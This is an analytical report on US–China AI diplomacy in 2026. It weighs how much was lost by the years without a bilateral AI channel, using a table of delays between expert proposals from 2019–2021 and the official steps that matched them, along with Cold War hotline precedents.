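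There is no public evidence that the incident channel is working. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 17 November 2026) noted that the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. As of early December, neither government seems to have announced that the channel had opened or that the November session of the AI dialogue had taken place. The governments may count the leaders' hour in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, or officials may have met privately.

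The trade side of the September agreement has been easier to follow. China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had met by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would meet soon (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Since the governments publicized a meeting they were pleased with, it would be odd for them to keep quiet about a successful first session on AI, though less odd to withhold the technical details of a crisis line.

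US–China rivalry continued despite the summit. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent insisted that competition had nothing to do with the agreement on human involvement. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

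### Leaders, events and earlier contacts

The timing of the official talks is the strongest reason to doubt that earlier contacts drove them. The talks started in 2024, stopped for two years and started again, while the Brookings–Tsinghua group met throughout. Contacts that stayed roughly constant cannot explain those changes. The presidents' decisions fit the dates much better, since each new stage followed a meeting between the two leaders.

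People who support unofficial dialogue largely accept this. In October 2026, Chan said it mattered to have a "green light from the top in China" before officials could engage, according to China Daily. Hass told Brookings that Trump and Xi had announced the dialogue in May knowing they would meet again in September, which pressured both governments to have something to show by then. Lower-level officials could not have created that deadline.

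The advance of AI after ChatGPT gave the leaders a reason to act. By 2026 Chinese experts were citing specific American models as evidence of rising risk. For example, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, cited Anthropic's Mythos. In September, shortly before the Washington summit, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they were slowing some of their work as a precaution. ABC News reported that these statements had helped create the conditions for the summit. In the same article, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said competition still makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

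Talks depended on the leaders wanting them as well as on progress in AI. Models improved a great deal between the end of 2024 and the spring of 2026, but the governments held no formal talks about them in that period. In 2026 the leaders also wanted to protect a truce in their trade war, and an AI dialogue was a fairly easy way to show that the relationship was improving.

Defenders of the earlier contacts can reply that such contacts affect what governments agree on more than when they meet. The UN resolution and the nuclear statement support this, since the drafters of both used ideas available before 2023. So does the Geneva meeting, where the delegations met on their leaders' orders and achieved little without common aims. R. David Edelman, who takes part in the Track 2 talks, told Brookings that after years of working on technology and foreign policy, he found it remarkable that AI was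 among the top issues for two presidents. When a subject becomes a priority that quickly, officials need ideas that others have already worked through.

So far there is little sign that the governments have used the Track 2 work in this way. 玉渊谭天 reported that the negotiators still had to settle what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. The American experts had already published a definition of "loss of control" in their glossary. If the governments use that definition in the rules for the incident channel, it would be the first documented link between the dialogue that began in 2019 and an official agreement.

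## What did the missing channel cost?

By the end of 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to several proposals that experts made between 2019 and 2021. The delay before each agreement is a rough measure of what the two countries lost by having no bilateral channel on AI. It leaves out losses that can't be dated, such as contacts that officials never made, and even a delay of years can be harmless.

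### Proposals from 2019 to 2021

In December 2019 Imbrie and Kania published a policy brief for CSET, the Georgetown technology centre, on measures that could correct misperceptions between great powers and guard against accidental escalation. A shorter CSET article, *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, suggested starting with common definitions and then comparing ways of testing AI systems. Under its proposal, American, Chinese and Russian officials would add AI safety to their existing talks on cyber security and nuclear weapons. If this went well, they could decide which safety research to share, such as work on failsafe mechanisms. The article also said that no single office in Washington kept track of the unofficial dialogues, so the US government might not know when one had produced something useful.

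In its interim report of November 2019, the NSCAI also said that official dialogue with China and Russia about nuclear command, other military uses of AI, and AI safety could make relations more stable, according to Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*. Pascal and Hwang thought this part of the report had received too little attention.

Two publications appeared on 12 January 2021, eight days before Biden took office. In *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI*, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) saw a chance for the new administration to reduce the risk of accidental conflict without giving up American military leadership. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre reviewed more than a dozen possible confidence-building measures and the drawbacks of each. The measures included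 a code of conduct, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous a vehicle is, areas that autonomous weapons may not enter, and human control over every nuclear launch.

The most developed idea was an "autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Countries would agree on how their autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near each other's forces, give notice before sending them into disputed areas, and perhaps set up a hotline. Such rules would avoid a common difficulty in AI arms control, because a navy can see whether a rival's drone keeps its distance even though it can't read the drone's software. Horowitz and Scharre offered all these measures for study, without advocating any of them.

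In its final report of March 2021, the NSCAI recommended measures including a public American pledge that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, to be followed by similar statements from Russia and China. The commissioners hoped that an American statement would reduce other countries' fear of a surprise attack launched by AI. They also wanted a strategic dialogue with China, which they thought could lead to a permanent dialogue on confidence-building measures for AI weapons.

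### How long the proposals waited

The table counts from a prominent version of each proposal to the first official step that matched it.

| Proposal | Made by | First official step | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official talks on AI | Fu and Allen, December 2020 | Geneva meeting, May 2024 | 41 |
| Pledge that only humans authorise nuclear use | NSCAI, March 2021 | Biden and Xi's statement, November 2024 | 44 |
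| Rules and a hotline for incidents | CNAS, January 2021 | Agreement on an AI incident channel, September 2026 | 68 |
| Human oversight of AI weapons | Fu and Allen, December 2020 | Agreement reported by Bessent, November 2026 | 71 |
| Common definitions | Imbrie and Kania, December 2019 | None by early December 2026 | 84 so far |

The length of the delay depends heavily on the dates chosen. Official talks began 54 months after the NSCAI's interim report, but the delay is only 35 months if it runs from Fu and Allen's essays to November 2023, when Biden and Xi agreed to hold the talks. The incident channel matches only part of the CNAS idea, since the governments have not published rules for how drones should behave. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposed a closer match in June 2024, and counting from then would cut the wait for the channel to 27 months.

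The figure for human oversight is the least reliable, because China has not confirmed the agreement and both governments had already accepted a similar principle at the UN in 2019.

### Why the delays overstate the cost of rivalry

For the proposals that the two governments eventually adopted, the months in the table are an upper bound on the delay that rivalry caused. Part of each delay would have occurred anyway, because governments need time to take up an outsider's idea, get their own departments to agree on it and negotiate.

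The nuclear pledge shows how far the true figure may fall below the bound. The United States made the pledge only in July 2022, 16 months after the NSCAI recommended it, and rivalry with China probably did not cause that wait. China could have joined the public American position at any time in the next 28 months, but the United States did not publicly invite it to do so until May 2024, six months before Xi agreed. American diplomats may have asked privately before then, but on the public record rivalry could explain between six and 28 months of delay.

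ChatGPT appeared 23 months into the 41-month gap before the Geneva meeting, and until then few governments wanted talks on advanced AI with anyone. For military AI, which the Pentagon had wanted to discuss much earlier, 41 months understates the delay, because neither defence ministry took part in Geneva. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but the published terms did not link it to AI.

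Cold War precedents give some idea of how long such agreements normally take. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over incidents at sea from 1967 to 1972, nearly as long as the wait for the AI incident channel. But they agreed on their hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The two countries were bitter rivals both times, so these cases can't show how fast friendly governments would have moved. They do suggest that the pace depends heavily on how urgent leaders think a problem is.

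The table also has no upper bound for common definitions, because they have no end date. Rivalry may have made the agreements weaker as well as later, but a count of months measures only the delay.

### Shared terms and familiar counterparts

Imbrie and Kania put definitions first because the same term can mean different things to each side. If an officer tells a foreign counterpart that a missile-warning system is "95 per cent reliable", this could mean that it detects 95 of every 100 real launches, or that 95 of every 100 alarms are real. Because real launches are rare, a system could easily meet the first standard while almost all its alarms were false. Gupta (2020), in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)*, notes that countries may also differ in how they weigh missed attacks against false alarms, and that each would benefit from knowing the other's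 choice.

The two governments still lack a shared vocabulary. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations for the new channel, points out that they have no shared definitions or procedures to fall back on. The Track 2 glossaries filled some of the gap from 2024. An official channel might have started that work several years earlier, but it is doubtful that it would have finished. CNAS observed that cyber security talks had suffered from a lack of agreed basic definitions, even though governments had been meeting about the subject for years.

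The two countries' ideas about risk stayed fairly close in the meantime. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies, mostly from 2023 or later, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The researchers relied on their own judgement and did not formally test whether different readers would classify a passage the same way. The overlap also shows only that the documents named similar worries, since two governments can both want "reliable" AI and disagree about what a reliable system is.

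The lack of personal contacts probably did more harm. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) blames the poor result in Geneva partly on a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation turned to politics and trade. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese government saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, whereas the Americans saw them as a specialised discussion of risk.

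Officials who had met a few times before would probably have discovered this difference in advance. But an earlier channel would not necessarily have produced such officials, because American political appointees mostly leave when the presidency changes hands. Many of those who might have met Chinese counterparts in 2019 or 2020 would have been out of government by 2024. It was also still unclear after Geneva who should attend. In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander feared another mismatch because China was rumoured to be sending a member of the Communist Party's top leadership.

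Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that in 2026 neither country had an institution with clear authority over evaluating advanced AI. In China, at least eight ministries and other bodies, including the PLA, had a stake in this. Regular meetings from 2019 might have pushed each government to decide who was in charge, but they would have started with even less expertise than in 2026.

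### Allen's argument about timing

John Allen, who led the American side of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, gave the main reason to think that the lost years mattered. In a December 2020 essay, he wrote that governments had begun to debate cyber security in earnest only after the world had built its networks and attackers had exploited them. Most AI weapons were still immature and few militaries had deployed them widely, so there was time to agree on limits first. Once a military has paid for a weapon and written it into its plans, it will be less willing to give it up. If Allen was right, some agreements that were possible in 2020 may no longer be possible after the four-year delay.

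*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a study of historical cases, lends him some support. It concludes that early steps, including regular dialogue with competitors, could improve the chances of arms control later. It also concludes that a complete ban on military AI is unworkable, but that states could prohibit some uses if they clearly defined what was banned and could check that others complied.

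History also gives reasons to be wary of moving early. CNAS notes that governments around 1900 correctly foresaw the dangers of poison gas and aerial bombing, but often wrote rules that did not suit the weapons as they later developed. Governments also tried to regulate submarines in the early twentieth century, but in the First World War the military advantage of ignoring the rules was too great. The old law of war at sea required a warship to provide for the safety of a merchant ship's crew, and a submarine that surfaced to do so could easily be sunk.

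Allen's argument also assumes that the two governments would have accepted limits in 2020 if they had been talking. But they were already talking at the UN about autonomous weapons, and neither would accept a limit that required a major sacrifice. A second forum would probably not have changed that. The argument is more convincing for modest rules about notice and safe distances. An earlier channel had the best chance of producing these because they do not require anyone to give up a weapon and do not depend much on how the technology develops.

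### Would a channel have helped in an incident?

No military AI system is publicly known to have caused a crisis between the United States and China before 2023. The closest precedents involved simpler machines. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. China returned it five days later, after the two governments had spoken through their ordinary contacts. They could hardly have handled the incident much better through a special channel for AI.

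In more serious incidents, the United States struggled to get China to answer. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that American calls on the hotline between the two capitals went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. The separate line between the defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, which is far too slow for an emergency. China did not use it when Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022 or during the balloon incident of early 2023.

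CNAS's *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023) treats the balloon incident as a warning of what could happen with newer technology. The incident also shows that a hotline can fail, since one existed and did not help. An AI channel opened in 2020 would have had to survive both disputes.

Some channels have worked better. The US–Soviet hotline replaced a system in which the Soviet ambassador in Washington gave urgent messages to a telegraph company's messenger and hoped he would not stop on the way. Leaders used the hotline during the Six Day War of 1967, according to Ruhl's article in Lawfare. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren find a more relevant model in the US–China maritime safety talks. They think the two countries can keep a dialogue going if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both see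 some practical value in it. But the maritime talks were interrupted at times, and dangerous encounters at sea and in the air continued.

The countries ran some risk by not having a channel, even though no incident is known to have occurred. But CNAS judged in 2021 that militaries were only beginning to adopt AI, so the chance of an accident in those years was probably small, and a channel that might have gone unanswered would have reduced it only slightly.

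### The case that little was lost

Sceptics can add that talks would have carried risks too, including that safety advice would help the PLA field better weapons. RAND accepts that danger for technical subjects but considers others much safer, such as frameworks for managing risk, how dangerously a system must behave to warrant alarm, and lessons from running a safety institute. CNAS drew a similar distinction for weapons testing. An army could describe which offices must approve a system without revealing the tests themselves. The governments could have discussed most of what experts wanted them to discuss before 2023 without sharing the riskier technical details.

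Talks might also have produced promises nobody kept. In 2018 Defense One wrote that states routinely violated the cyberspace norms they had discussed, because they shared few interests and could not hold each other to account. The NSCAI admitted that nobody could verify its nuclear pledge either. It defended the pledge as an answer to "a classic prisoner's dilemma", but the situation its reasoning describes is not a prisoner's dilemma.

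The commissioners argued that countries would have less reason to build automated nuclear launch systems if they were confident that others were not building them. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers to keep humans in charge as long as it expects the other to do the same, and would automate mainly out of fear. A promise can help even without inspections, because neither side gains by breaking it. Such a promise would be worthless in a prisoner's dilemma, where each country would gain by automating whatever the other did.

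A government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders in a first strike might want automatic retaliation regardless of what other countries do. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated system for this purpose. Such a government could refuse to sign the pledge, or sign it and cheat. CNAS thought cheating would do little harm because most countries would sign only if the pledge already matched their practice.

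That answers the objection but also makes the loss smaller, because a late pledge changes very little if countries sign only what they already do. MacCarthy and Schonander similarly say of the 2024 statement that each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, and that the two negotiated only when and where to say so. The delay postponed reassurance, and neither government is known to have been planning to automate its launches in the meantime.

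Talks can also become a bargaining tool. China could have demanded relief from American sanctions in return for attending, or walked out to punish the United States over something else. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by a veteran American diplomat, concedes that unrelated disputes have derailed some past efforts and that others became sessions for airing grievances. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that harmless conversations can gradually lead to binding limits, which rivals then exploit. Its examples are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly broke on a huge scale.

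Even so, the institute supports talking to China, as long as the United States does not agree to limit its AI companies. To leave less room for bargaining, MacCarthy and Schonander would have each side only describe its methods, without making concessions or discussing export controls. China might have refused this format before 2023, as it refused the Pentagon, but the United States would have lost little by offering it.

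The last objection is that there was little to regulate before 2023. Neither government yet had an institute for testing advanced models, so officials would have had few results to compare. Singer (2026) considers 2026 "a much better time than 2024" for AI diplomacy between the two countries, and by the same logic 2020 would have been worse than either. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that intense competition makes diplomacy essential, but this argument is weaker for systems that nobody had built.

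The objection is hard to answer for frontier risk, but it does not apply to military AI. The Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for military AI in early 2020, and the Track 2 teams' memos on how such systems fail would have given American and Chinese officers enough to discuss at a first meeting.
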